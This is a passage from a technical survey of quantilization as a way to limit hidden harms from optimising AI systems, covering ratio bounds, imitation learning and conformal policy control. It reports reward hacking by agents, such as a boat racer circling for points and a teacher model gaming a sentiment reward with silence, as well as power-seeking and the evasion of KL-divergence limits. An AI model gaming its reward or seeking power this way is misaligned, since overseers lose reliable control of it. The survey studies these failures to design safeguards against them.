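Taylor notes that independent quantilization would not lead to this outcome, which seems right as long as each order's score covers only its own profit. But an agent with $q = 0.5$ that faces two equally likely orders always takes the higher-scoring one, so the bound does not restrict it. If the score also included the program's later earnings, the agent could choose the matching bit every minute and never exceed its cap. A per-step ratio bound therefore gives little protection when designers divide a task into many small choices and score each by its distant results.

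Taylor thought independent quantilization was usually safe in practice, and asked for a constraint that would allow it but forbid the trader that writes programs. A partial answer exists when $\gamma$ makes each choice independently. If the total cost is a sum of terms that each depend on at most $k$ choices, the expected cost is at most $B^k$ times that of $\gamma$, however long the run. The additive case has $k = 1$, and the newspaper example has $k = 2$. But operators still have to judge how many choices a harm could depend on, and if they looked only at the orders, they would not guess that the harm from the trading program depends on a million.

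### Quantilizing whole plans

The designer can avoid these assumptions by treating everything the system will do as one decision. Each action is then a complete plan that specifies what to do in every situation that may arise, and $\gamma$ is a distribution over plans that people would follow. The quantilizer ranks plans by their expected total score, draws one from the top fraction $q$, and follows it to the end.

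The equivalence proof did not depend on how long an action takes, so the guarantee still holds that no harm becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely, even one that depends on a million orders in combination. If the trading AI quantilized whole plans with $q = 1/8$, no particular file could be more than eight times as likely as it is with random orders.

Joint quantilizing performs worse than separate quantilizing because totals over many independent choices cluster near their average, so the best eighth of plans is only slightly better than a typical one. If the agent plays 100 of Taylor's games, joint quantilizing at 12.5 per cent earns an average of about 54.8 per game, compared with 50 for $\gamma$ and 93.75 for separate quantilizing. Over 10,000 games, the gain over $\gamma$ falls to about 1 per cent.

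Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose a task has 20 steps and people get each one right half the time, so they complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step at $q = 0.5$ may succeed every time, while one that quantilizes whole plans needs a $q$ of about one in a million to succeed reliably. But any policy that succeeds reliably makes success about a million times as likely as it is under $\gamma$, so its density ratio must reach about a million for at least one plan.

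Computation is also harder. With two options at each of 1,000 steps, there are $2^{1000}$ possible sequences of actions, so no computer can list them. The agent can still sample from $\gamma$ if $q$ is not too small, but it needs a way to predict the result of each complete plan.

The agent must also keep to the plan it draws. If it draws a new plan every morning from the top tenth of those still open to it, the ratios multiply again, and after six days the cap on the density ratio is a million. The same happens if the operators start a new run whenever the last one ends. They have to decide how long each bound should apply, and harms that build up over several periods can exceed the bound for one.

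Carey quantilized whole policies in the three simulated tasks, ranking demonstrations by their score over a complete episode. Carey notes that two sources of error could weaken the guarantee: the system has only samples from the base distribution, and it only approximates the quantilizer's distribution.

The method departed further on Hopper, the simulated robot, where the system averaged the movements its neural networks predicted for each joint instead of sampling one. If demonstrators push a joint fully forward half the time and fully back the other half, the average is no movement, which none of them chose. Quantilizing helped most on Hopper, but because the system averaged movements there, that result provides little evidence about whether the ratio bound works over many steps.

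### Limiting the time spent in each state

Quantilizing each decision separately can fail when actions change the situation, even if costs add up over time. Suppose a drone moves one step left or right every second, $\gamma$ picks either direction with equal probability, and the only hidden cost comes from being above a crowd ten steps to the right. A ratio bound of 2 per step allows a policy that always flies right. Under that policy, the drone is certain to be above the crowd after ten seconds, whereas under $\gamma$ the probability is $1/1{,}024$.

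Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, solves a version of this problem by bounding how much time the agent spends in each state. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and actions, and in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent knows these probabilities. Each step counts for less than the one before it by a constant factor $\lambda$ (geometric discounting).

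Let $d_p(s)$ be the share of discounted time that a policy $p$ spends in state $s$, and $d_\gamma(s)$ the share under the trusted policy. The hidden cost is a non-negative penalty that depends only on the current state and averages at most 1 under the trusted policy. A number $\eta$ converts penalties into units of reward. If an adversary chooses the worst such penalty, the value that $p$ can guarantee is

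$$\sum_s d_p(s)\,R(s)\;-\;\eta\,\max_s\frac{d_p(s)}{d_\gamma(s)},$$

where $R(s)$ is the proxy reward in state $s$. A quantilal policy is one that maximises this value. The trusted policy has a largest ratio of 1, so the quantilal policy's guarantee is always at least the trusted policy's average reward minus $\eta$.

The bound does not grow with the number of steps. If the trusted policy spends 0.1 per cent of its time above the crowd and the chosen policy's largest ratio is 5, the drone spends at most 0.5 per cent of its time there, however long it flies.

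If the agent could divide its time among the states in any proportions, the solution would be an ordinary quantilizer that ranks states by reward. Usually it cannot. For example, a robot that works in two rooms has to spend time in the corridor between them. The best policy must account for such constraints, so it can't simply draw from the top fraction of states.

Kosoy finds the policy with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the guaranteed value and, for every state and action, the share of time $\varphi(s,a)$ that the agent spends in $s$ taking $a$. There are four requirements:

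- The shares are non-negative and add up to 1.
- The time spent in each state matches the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from other states.
- The agent spends no time in states that the trusted policy never visits.
- For every remaining state $s$, the guaranteed value is at most the average reward minus $\eta\,d_p(s)/d_\gamma(s)$.

In state $s$, the agent then takes action $a$ with probability $\varphi(s,a)$ divided by the total time it spends in $s$. The program needs only one constraint of the last kind per state because the worst penalty can fall entirely on one state, just as the worst cost fell on one action in the equivalence proof.

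The theorem is that an algorithm can compute an exact quantilal policy in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem's description. It assumes that discounting is geometric and that all the numbers in the problem are rational. Kosoy had previously shown only that an algorithm could approximate the policy to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. The policy is also simple to carry out because it depends only on the current state, though unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the linear program has 10,001 unknowns, which an ordinary computer can easily handle.

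This efficiency depends on the penalty being a function of the current state. To cover the trading program, the state would have to include the record of every earlier order. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible records, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would be useless. Kosoy's result therefore helps with harms that depend on which states a system is in and for how long, but it does not solve the problem of harms that depend on long histories.

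### Choosing at random when rewards may be false

Unlike Kosoy's agent, the agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* doesn't know its environment and has no trusted policy to compare itself with. It learns by trial and error from observed rewards, which are false in the corrupt states. For example, a system trained on a boat-racing game circled repeatedly, hitting the same targets, and scored about 20 per cent more than a winning strategy while losing every race.

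All rewards are between 0 and 1, and the designers know only that corrupt states make up at most a fraction $f$ of the total. In the simple version, they also assume that the agent can reach every state from every other and can stay in any state. Finally, they assume that good states are common, meaning that for any level $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of states have a true reward below $\delta$. At least half of the states therefore have a true reward of at least ½.

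After exploring, the agent settles at random in one of the states whose observed reward is at least $\delta$. At least a fraction $1-\delta$ of all states pass this threshold if the corruption does not hide any good ones, so the chance of picking a corrupt state is at most $f/(1-\delta)$. (Hiding good states uses up part of the permitted corruption, which leaves the bound intact.) An honest state pays at least $\delta$, so the expected true reward per step is at least

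$$\delta\Big(1-\frac{f}{1-\delta}\Big).$$

The best threshold is $\delta = 1-\sqrt f$, which guarantees a reward of at least $(1-\sqrt f)^2$. No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so the regret (the shortfall from the best possible policy) is at most $1-(1-\sqrt f)^2$ per step in the long run. This bound is about 0.06 if one state in 1,000 is corrupt and 0.19 if one in 100 is.

The base distribution gives every state equal probability, and the agent makes no state more than $1/(1-\delta) = 1/\sqrt f$ times as likely as that. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, this bound is about 32, and the agent has at most about a 3 per cent chance of settling in a corrupt state. The agent makes a single random choice that covers its whole future, so the ratios do not multiply across decisions.

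Everitt and colleagues prove that two agents that do not randomise in this way can have regret close to 1 in environments that satisfy the same assumptions. One maximises observed reward, and the other treats observed rewards as evidence and maximises expected true reward. If the second agent cannot tell which states are corrupt, it settles on the observed reward that seems most promising, and in the worst environment the state with that reward is corrupt.

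Random choice helps because such an environment can exploit any predictable choice. The paper compares this to Quicksort, which sorts most lists quickly but a few very slowly. Programmers often shuffle a list before sorting it, so that no particular list is reliably slow. Corrupt states tend to be the ones an agent prefers, as in the boat race. If they were scattered at random, the agent would gain nothing by randomising.

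The agent's performance also depends on whether it randomises over actions or states. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and 99 others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Common learning methods sometimes try a random action, which leads to the corrupt state 99 times in 100. The quantilising agent picks between the two states with equal probability, so its true reward is nearly ½ on average.

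Picking at random among high-scoring policies can fail for a similar reason. If many routes lead to and from one corrupt state, most high-scoring policies may get their reward there. The ratio bound still holds, but corruption is already common under a base distribution that gives every policy equal probability.

In environments where the agent cannot stay in one state, Everitt and colleagues require each candidate policy to collect its rewards from a separate set of states. Each state in the set must contribute a minimum share of that policy's reward. The agent picks a state at random from all the sets combined and follows the policy whose set contains it, so it is more likely to choose a policy that collects rewards in many states.

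With $N_\delta$ states in the combined sets and at most $m$ corrupt states, the regret is at most $1-\delta(1-m/N_\delta)$ per step. This guarantee is often weak, because an agent that must travel between rewards spends little time in any rewarding state, and suitable sets may exist only when $\delta$ is close to 0. The method is also impractical because the agent must first estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state. With five actions and 25 states, there are about $3\times10^{17}$ such policies, even without counting those that randomise.

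The experiment compared the simple agent with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action, and with a softmax version that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values. The grid had 25 tiles, including one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles gave a reward of 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

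| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent did much better with two or four goal tiles, even though the grid breaks the assumption that good states are common. All three thresholds admit the same tiles (the goals and the corrupt one), so an agent that follows the definition should average 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four, whatever the threshold. The results for two and four goals are roughly in line with this, but the one-goal results of 0.13 and 0.05 are far below 0.45 and harder to explain.

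Individual runs also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.32 to 0.45 when there were two or four goals. An agent that draws once and stays put earns either 0.9 at every step or nothing. The agent also has to visit the corrupt tile while exploring, so the method suits false rewards that do harm only if the agent lingers. It would not protect against a state where a single visit is a disaster.

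## What the base distribution must be like

The hidden harm a quantilizer can do is limited to a multiple of the harm done by the base distribution $\gamma$, so $\gamma$ itself must do little harm. Ordinary human behaviour may not meet this requirement even if its benefits offset its harms, because the limit depends only on the harms.

### Butterfly effects

Small choices can have large and distant consequences, known as butterfly effects. A driver's choice of road changes the traffic behind them, which may cause a crash or prevent one. Over a driver's career, the crashes caused and prevented this way may well cancel out.

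They need not cancel for a quantilizer. Suppose a firm uses one to choose routes for its vans, and $\gamma$ is the distribution of routes its drivers take. The figures are invented, and the unlisted effects are in the same units as the score.

| Route | γ | Proxy utility (parcels an hour) | Unlisted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Street | 0.5 | 12 | −50 |
| School Road | 0.5 | 10 | +50 |

The vans cause accidents on Market Street, but on School Road they slow other traffic, which prevents accidents. These effects average zero under $\gamma$. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ always picks Market Street because it scores higher, so it delivers one more parcel an hour than the drivers' average but causes a harm of 50. The bound still holds because it applies to the harm alone, without subtracting the benefits. That harm averages 25 under $\gamma$, and the quantilizer doubles it, which is the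 most the bound allows.

This outcome requires the score to favour the harmful route. If there were 1,000 equally common routes, with effects of +50 or −50 unrelated to their scores, the average effect in the top-scoring half would usually be within 5 of zero. Operators can reasonably ignore butterfly effects if they believe these are unrelated to the score, but the density ratio is no evidence for that belief.

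Moral rules that count harms more heavily than benefits have the same problem. If every trip to the shops is as likely to cause a distant death as to prevent one, such a rule seems to forbid going out.

One response is to count fewer kinds of harm. MIRI mentions a variant that Taylor calls "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires low impact only within a restricted domain. If the firm counted only damage to its vans and parcels, the cost of $\gamma$ would be small again and the limit would be useful, but it would give no protection against traffic accidents.

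### What the score may leave out

The van example is a special case of Carey's proof that only an exact copy of $\gamma$ has any guarantee when unlisted harms and benefits are both unlimited. Any other policy $p$ takes some action $a^+$ more often than $\gamma$ does and some action $a^-$ less often. Suppose $a^+$ does harm of $L/\gamma(a^+)$ and $a^-$ brings a benefit of $L/\gamma(a^-)$. Under $\gamma$ these cancel, whatever $L$ is. Under $p$ they leave a net loss of

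$$L\left[\frac{p(a^+)}{\gamma(a^+)}-\frac{p(a^-)}{\gamma(a^-)}\right],$$

which grows without limit as $L$ does. In the van example $L$ is 25 and the two ratios are 2 and 0, so the loss is 50. A much gentler quantilizer has the same problem, since any gap between the ratios is enough.

A similar argument explains why copying or maximising is better than quantilizing when unlisted harms cannot exceed some amount $c$ per action but unlisted benefits have no limit. If the quantilizer never takes some ordinary action, that action's benefit might be what offsets a harm of $c$ from everything else people do. The quantilizer can then lose $c$ on every decision. A maximiser can lose no more than that and scores higher.

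Quantilizing requires that the score leave out no large benefits, which is more plausible for narrow tasks than for broad ones. A system that ran a country's research budget for years could bring about or prevent enormous benefits that nobody had listed. For such a task, copying people would be the only policy with a guarantee, and although a copy may think faster than the people it imitates, it would not think better than they do.

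Even on a narrow task, the operators must be content with results somewhat better than a person's, and everything they care about must appear either in the score or in what the demonstrators do. The score must also vary enough among ordinary actions to be worth pursuing. If the hidden cost of $\gamma$ averages $\varepsilon$, quantilizing improves on the guarantee for copying only if the lowest-scoring ordinary action scores more than $\varepsilon$ below the average. In the fundraising example, the average is 2.86, the lowest score is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, so the gap of 1.86 is just large enough.

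### Human demonstrations in three games

In Carey's three simulated tasks, recordings of people playing served as samples from $\gamma$. Carey played all 901 games of Mountain Car. Carey and a student volunteer spent about four hours in total recording Hopper. The Video Pinball recordings came from a public collection of people playing Atari games.

Carey trained the maximisers with standard reinforcement learning methods, using SARSA for Mountain Car, PPO for Hopper, and Rainbow (over 50 million frames) for Video Pinball. Each maximiser scored without doing the intended task. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between the bumpers, where it could bounce forever.

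Differences between the base distributions $\gamma$ help explain the quantilizers' mixed results. In Hopper, people who leaned further forward tended to do better, so the score was a good guide within the range of human play and a bad one only outside it. Quantilizers are meant for this situation, and Hopper is where the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat imitation.

In Mountain Car, smaller values of $q$ raised the score as intended, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Rightward position seems to have been a poor guide to speed even among human games. In Video Pinball, lowering $q$ had no clear effect on the score. Lowering $q$ should raise the score if a quantilizer is working as designed, so this result probably reflects poor imitation of the best games and is only weak evidence against the theorem.

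### When good and bad plans share the top fraction

A base distribution can do very little harm on average and still have a dangerous top fraction. Suppose people who attempt a task succeed safely with probability $g$ and succeed in a harmful way with probability $b$, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. A quantilizer with $q = g + b$ always succeeds, and it does so harmfully with probability

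$$\frac{b}{g+b}.$$

If $g$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.001, this is about 1 per cent. If both are 0.001, it rises to 50 per cent, even though people do harm no more often than in the first case. If every success is harmful, no choice of $q$ helps, because the problem is in the score itself.

$q$ can also be too large or too small. With $g = 0.1$ and $q = 0.5$, about four draws in five are failures. If harmful successes score slightly higher than safe ones, then at $q = 0.001$ every draw is harmful.

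An alternative design picks among all actions that score within, say, 10 per cent of the best available. This avoids mediocre actions but is more likely to leave only harmful ones. In the fundraising example, only the invented emergency qualifies, since it scores 100 and the next best action scores 4. The density ratio also has no limit fixed in advance, because it depends on how much probability $\gamma$ gives to the qualifying actions.

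Operators can sometimes improve the ratio of $g$ to $b$ by changing the task. If they want a paperclip, for example, they can give a score of 1 for making one, with no extra credit for more, and leave wire and pliers within reach. Perhaps nine people in ten would then bend the wire into a clip, and one in a million would do something dangerous. A quantilizer that draws from the successful plans would do something dangerous about 1.1 times in a million. If the room were empty, only one person in a million might find a safe method, and half of the successful plans would be dangerous.

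The operators must judge whether a safe plan exists, and they have good reason to think one does if they could carry it out themselves with the same materials. The capped score also suits the alternative design, because the operators know the best possible score in advance.

### Learning γ from people

Letting $\gamma$ be random motor commands would avoid the need for human data, but a humanoid robot that moves at random will nearly always just twitch on the floor, so $q$ would have to be tiny before the robot did anything useful. If people steer the same robot with a joystick and make coffee in half their attempts, a quantilizer over whole attempts with $q = 0.25$ should make coffee every time, and any harm is at most four times as likely as when people steer.

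Nobody can write down the distribution of what people would do, so a model has to learn it from records of their behavior. A very accurate model may assign nearly all the probability to one next action for a given person. The quantilizer then has little to choose from, and the variety that remains may come from the model's errors. People could add variety by deliberately acting at random, though it is unclear how they should do this without adding bad actions.

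A more serious difficulty is that a model can imitate people well and still assign some probability to things they would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for agents whose KL divergence from a learned model is limited, but it also affects quantilizers.

Training penalises an imitator heavily for giving low probability to what people did, but only slightly for spreading a little probability over things they never do. Suppose people never press a certain button, and the imitator presses it once in 10,000 decisions. The imitator is nearly perfect by the usual measure of training error, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ that treats it as $\gamma$ may press the button one time in ten. The quantilizer's density ratio to the imitator is 1,000, the most that $q$ allows, but its ratio to the people's behaviour is infinite.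 To use the bound, the operators therefore need to know how much harm the imitator does, and they can't get that figure from the record of what people did.

### Why more data may not help

A theorem by Cohen and colleagues suggests that more data would not make the imitator's stray probability negligible. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator $\xi$ that learns by Solomonoff induction. This imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave, and halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit in its program.

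Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as a power cut at the factory where the system works. Any hypothesis that fits the record so far can be altered to predict, from the first power cut onwards, actions that nearly maximise the proxy utility $U$. The two hypotheses make identical predictions until the power cut, so earlier data cannot favour one over the other. The altered program is longer only by the code that describes $E$, describes $U$ and searches for a good policy. If this code takes $\Delta$ bits, the altered hypothesis has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight.

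An agent can exploit this weight. For any value $v$ below the best attainable, there is a policy $\pi$ worth more than $v$ whose divergence from the imitator, over its whole future and measured in bits, is at most about

$$d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big).$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its argument, $d$ is a small constant and $h$ is the history so far. The last term is there because the program must specify when the search stops. The agent uses up these bits roughly once, because after it has begun to maximise, the imitator's predictions shift towards more maximising, and continuing takes almost no extra bits. If the total were 100 bits, an agent that took a million actions would need an average allowance of only 0.0001 bits per action.

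The amount of training data does not appear in the formula. With more data, more of the simple events have already happened, so $E$ has to be more complicated, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time even though their makers have enormous datasets.

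A quantilizer with a moderate $q$ is at less risk, because at $q = 0.01$ it can multiply the weight of the maximising hypothesis by at most 100, which matters little if that weight is near $2^{-100}$. The danger grows when the task is so hard that only a very small $q$ would work. The theorem also describes an imitator that no computer can run, and applying it to safety requires assuming that near-maximal scores are dangerous and that the agent is clever enough to find the policies that earn them.

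### The silent teacher

To see whether real models behave this way, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the base distribution for the teacher's. The agent's reward was how positive each student reply sounded to a second program, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each conversation stopped at 256 tokens, the word fragments that such models produce. For the whole conversation, the agent had a budget of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, so 10 nats correspond to a ratio of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.)

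With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the second program rated the student's empty replies as neutral, which gave a reliable reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its allowance on the first few empty replies. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none. The teacher also used part of the allowance once to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, it stayed silent less reliably, but used almost all of its allowance trying.

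Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The less optimised teacher usually won.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

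When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the budget per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

The experiment supports part of the theory. In it, an agent redirects an imitator to a simple pattern, silence, while departing little from the imitator's distribution. But silence's high reward is not what makes it simple, so the result does not confirm that high-scoring policies are simple in general. The claim that people would not behave this way is also a guess. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, but badly formatted transcripts could make blank turns more common than that.

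### An imitator that asks for help

The same paper proposes a different imitator as the base distribution. This imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. Where the hypotheses disagree, the imitator's action probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help.

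The designers choose the set by ranking hypotheses by current weight and including each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. If the true description of the demonstrator has prior weight $w$, and $\alpha$ is less than $\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ that description always stays in the set. In that case, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does.

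This property solves the problem of the unpressed button. If a policy's density ratio relative to the cautious imitator is at most $B$, its ratio relative to the demonstrator is also at most $B$. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for KL divergence. The system then follows their rule "don't do anything I mightn't do" instead of avoiding only what it knows a person wouldn't do.

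The drawback is that the system sometimes has no permitted action and must wait for a person. An earlier theorem limits how often this happens by showing that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over all time, is finite. This still allows many requests, since a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ satisfies the limit and produces about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

No one knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss a plausible hypothesis. They also expect any rule strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour to limit how far a system can surpass people.

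### Delegation and power-seeking

Seizing resources helps with almost any goal, as does handing control to a maximiser. MIRI's answer to both dangers is that a quantilizer will rarely take actions that are very unlikely under $\gamma$.

A theorem about quantilizers in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* appears to support the opposite conclusion. The paper examines what an agent does under most ways of assigning utilities to outcomes. Its main example is a simplified Pac-Man game with three outcomes. Pac-Man can walk into a ghost and die, or go the other way and end up with a cherry or an apple. If utilities of 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to these outcomes in every possible order, a maximiser chooses death in two of the six orders and survival in the other four.

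The paper calls a decision rule retargetable if some swap of utilities between outcomes turns every case where the rule chooses the smaller set of outcomes into one where it chooses the larger set. It proves that, across all the ways of reordering the utilities, a retargetable rule favours the larger set at least as often as the smaller. Staying alive keeps more options open, so the paper describes favouring the larger set as a tendency to seek power. This tendency does not depend on maximising, and quantilizers have it too.

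The result for quantilizers, however, assumes a base distribution that gives every option equal probability. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis with a chapter on the same theory, states the result under the same assumption. A calculation for the three outcomes shows how much that assumption matters. The table gives Pac-Man's chance of survival, and each row covers two of the six orders.

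| Utility of death | Maximiser | Quantilizer, q = 0.5, equal base probabilities | Quantilizer, q = 0.5, death has base probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Lowest | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

When the base distribution gives death, the cherry and the apple equal probability, the quantilizer favours survival in the same four orders as the maximiser. When it gives death a probability of 0.9 and the cherry and the apple 0.05 each, the quantilizer favours death in all six orders. Swapping the utilities can't reverse this choice, because the swap leaves the caps unchanged.

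If "death" stands for letting people switch the system off, the last column shows the behaviour operators want. They get it only if $\gamma$ nearly always allows the shutdown. A distribution over random plans doesn't guarantee this, and a distribution over human plans may not either. People who run businesses borrow money, hire staff and lobby officials. If a tenth of the plans in $\gamma$ involve gathering far more influence than the task needs, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ may choose such a plan every time.

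Aiming for less than the maximum doesn't remove this risk. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips could still come into conflict with everyone who objects to the factories. If people could meet such a target only by overriding the objectors, the highest-scoring plans in $\gamma$ would override them too.

### Improving the distribution with quantilizers

Abram Demski proposed letting quantilizers help construct their own base distributions. The first version of this idea, recursive quantilization, is dated July 2018 on LessWrong. Demski gave a formal model of it in *Learning Normativity*, an agenda for teaching machines what people mean by "should". *Learning Normativity* argues that people's behaviour holds much of the information about norms, but that a machine cannot learn norms from behaviour alone. *Recursive Quantilizers II*, posted in December 2020, corrects the formal model.

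The corrected procedure searches for a good question-answering system. People supply a distribution over such systems that they consider safe, along with a rough way to score them, and a quantilizer draws from the highest-scoring part of this distribution. The procedure then draws two of these systems independently, so that no system has to evaluate itself. It asks one for a better safe distribution and the other for a better way to score systems. It quantilizes again with their answers and repeats the process until another round changes nothing.

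People's feedback always shapes the first round, where the procedure takes it literally. If people mark some behaviour as bad, systems that show it score poorly. People can also mark down systems that fail to penalise that behaviour in other systems. In later rounds, the systems are supposed to interpret the feedback more intelligently and recognise people's mistakes. The practical version trains a model to approximate the results of each round before starting the next. Demski warns that people should add new feedback early, because a system that has gone through many rounds may dismiss it as an error.

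*Recursive Quantilizers II* also gives reasons to doubt that quantilizers are the right tool for this. The ratio bounds multiply from round to round, as they do over repeated decisions, so the limit on risk eventually becomes useless. A better argument might show that each round detects catastrophes more reliably than the last. If each round's risk were half that of the round before, the total over all rounds would be at most twice the first round's risk. Demski has no such argument and instead suggests continuing only if the risk halves each round. But earlier systems would have to estimate the risk, and one bad estimate could lead to a catastrophe.

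The other problem concerns the first distribution. A random draw that produces a poor score will corrupt the next round, and nothing in the procedure corrects the error. Capable systems that share their makers' values may also be rarer than capable systems with some other coherent set of values. If one system in a billion is of the first kind and ten in a billion are of the second, a quantilizer that finds capable systems will pick one with the wrong values ten times in eleven.

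In the comments, Demski suggests sampling only small modifications of the current system. Good systems then don't need to be common among all possible systems, as long as catastrophic changes are rare among small ones. But "small" is hard to define, because changing one answer might seem minor yet produce a system that later prefers to reverse its own values. Demski considers measures that also compare the systems each candidate would choose, and the systems those would choose in turn, but each added generation makes sampling harder.

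A commenter doubted that any method could remain safe at every level of capability, and preferred methods whose failures people can notice and repair. One such system would revert to a safe baseline policy outside a list of approved situations, and people would add to the list over time. It would be less useful at first, but its failures would mostly be tasks it could not do.

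## Setting the bound from data: conformal policy control

The operators of a quantilizer have to choose the ratio bound by judgement, because nobody has measured the hidden harm. But some harms can be measured. A laboratory that orders new proteins soon learns which ones its cells cannot produce, and a company can check a medical chatbot's answers against reference texts. In such cases, the operators can choose an acceptable failure rate and use past records to work out how large a density ratio that rate allows.

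Earlier methods left the choice of bound to trial and error. *Beyond the training set* (Damani, Brookes and colleagues, 2023) trained a classifier to tell a design program's training examples from its new designs, as Goldwasser and colleagues did with handwritten letters. It used the classifier's score, a stand-in for the density ratio, to measure how far the new designs had shifted from the training examples. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a safety filter whose cut-off the user must tune by hand. Penalties on KL divergence have the same drawback, since operators can't tell from the size of a penalty how often the system will fail. To find out, they would have to run the untested policies.

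The method of Prinster and colleagues needs a safe policy, whose failure rate the operators already accept, and an optimised policy $p$, which can be trained in any way. The safe policy serves as the base distribution $\gamma$, and records of its behaviour determine how far the system may move from $\gamma$ towards $p$.

### Estimating a new policy's failures from old records

Importance weighting estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another, by counting each sample in proportion to its density ratio. If $\ell(a)$ is the measured loss from action $a$, then

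$$\sum_a p(a)\,\ell(a)=\sum_a \gamma(a)\,\frac{p(a)}{\gamma(a)}\,\ell(a),$$

because $\gamma(a)$ cancels. The operators can calculate the ratio themselves, since they have both policies. They only need the world to tell them $\ell$, and the safe policy's records do that.

In an invented example, a laboratory's safe policy mostly proposes small changes to a known protein, while its optimised policy tends to propose large ones. The laboratory has made 200 designs from the safe policy. A design that the laboratory's cells cannot produce counts as a loss of 1.

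| Design | γ | p | Density ratio | Records | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 140 | 7 |
| A few changes | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 50 | 10 |
| Many changes | 0.05 | 0.60 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

The safe policy failed 25 times in 200, or 12.5 per cent. Multiplying each group's failures by its density ratio gives 109 in 200, so the optimised policy would fail about 54.5 per cent of the time. The laboratory gets this estimate without making any of that policy's designs. But the estimate depends heavily on the ten designs with many changes. If six of them had failed instead of eight, the estimate would have been 42.5 per cent.

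This sensitivity is dangerous when the operators use the estimates to choose a policy. If they estimate the risk of many candidates and take the boldest one that looks safe, they tend to pick one whose estimated risk is too low by chance.

### The constrained policy and its real density ratio

The candidates lie between the two policies, and a threshold $\beta$ determines where:

$$p_\beta(a)=\frac{\min\{p(a),\,\beta\gamma(a)\}}{\psi(\beta)},\qquad \psi(\beta)=\sum_a\min\{p(a),\,\beta\gamma(a)\}.$$

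The numerator caps the optimised policy's probabilities at $\beta$ times the safe policy's, and dividing by $\psi(\beta)$ makes the results sum to 1. The resulting policy $p_\beta$ equals $\gamma$ when $\beta$ is small enough that the cap applies everywhere, and $p$ when $\beta$ is large enough that it applies nowhere. A system that responds to a context, such as a patient's question, does the same calculation for each context.

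Prinster and colleagues call $\beta$ a likelihood-ratio bound, but dividing by $\psi(\beta)$ changes the final ratio. An action capped at $\beta$ ends up $\beta/\psi(\beta)$ times as likely as under $\gamma$, which is usually more than $\beta$ because $\psi(\beta)$ is at most 1. In the laboratory example, a threshold of 1 allows no increase before the division, but $\psi(1)$ is 0.4, so designs with a few or many changes become 2.5 times as common.

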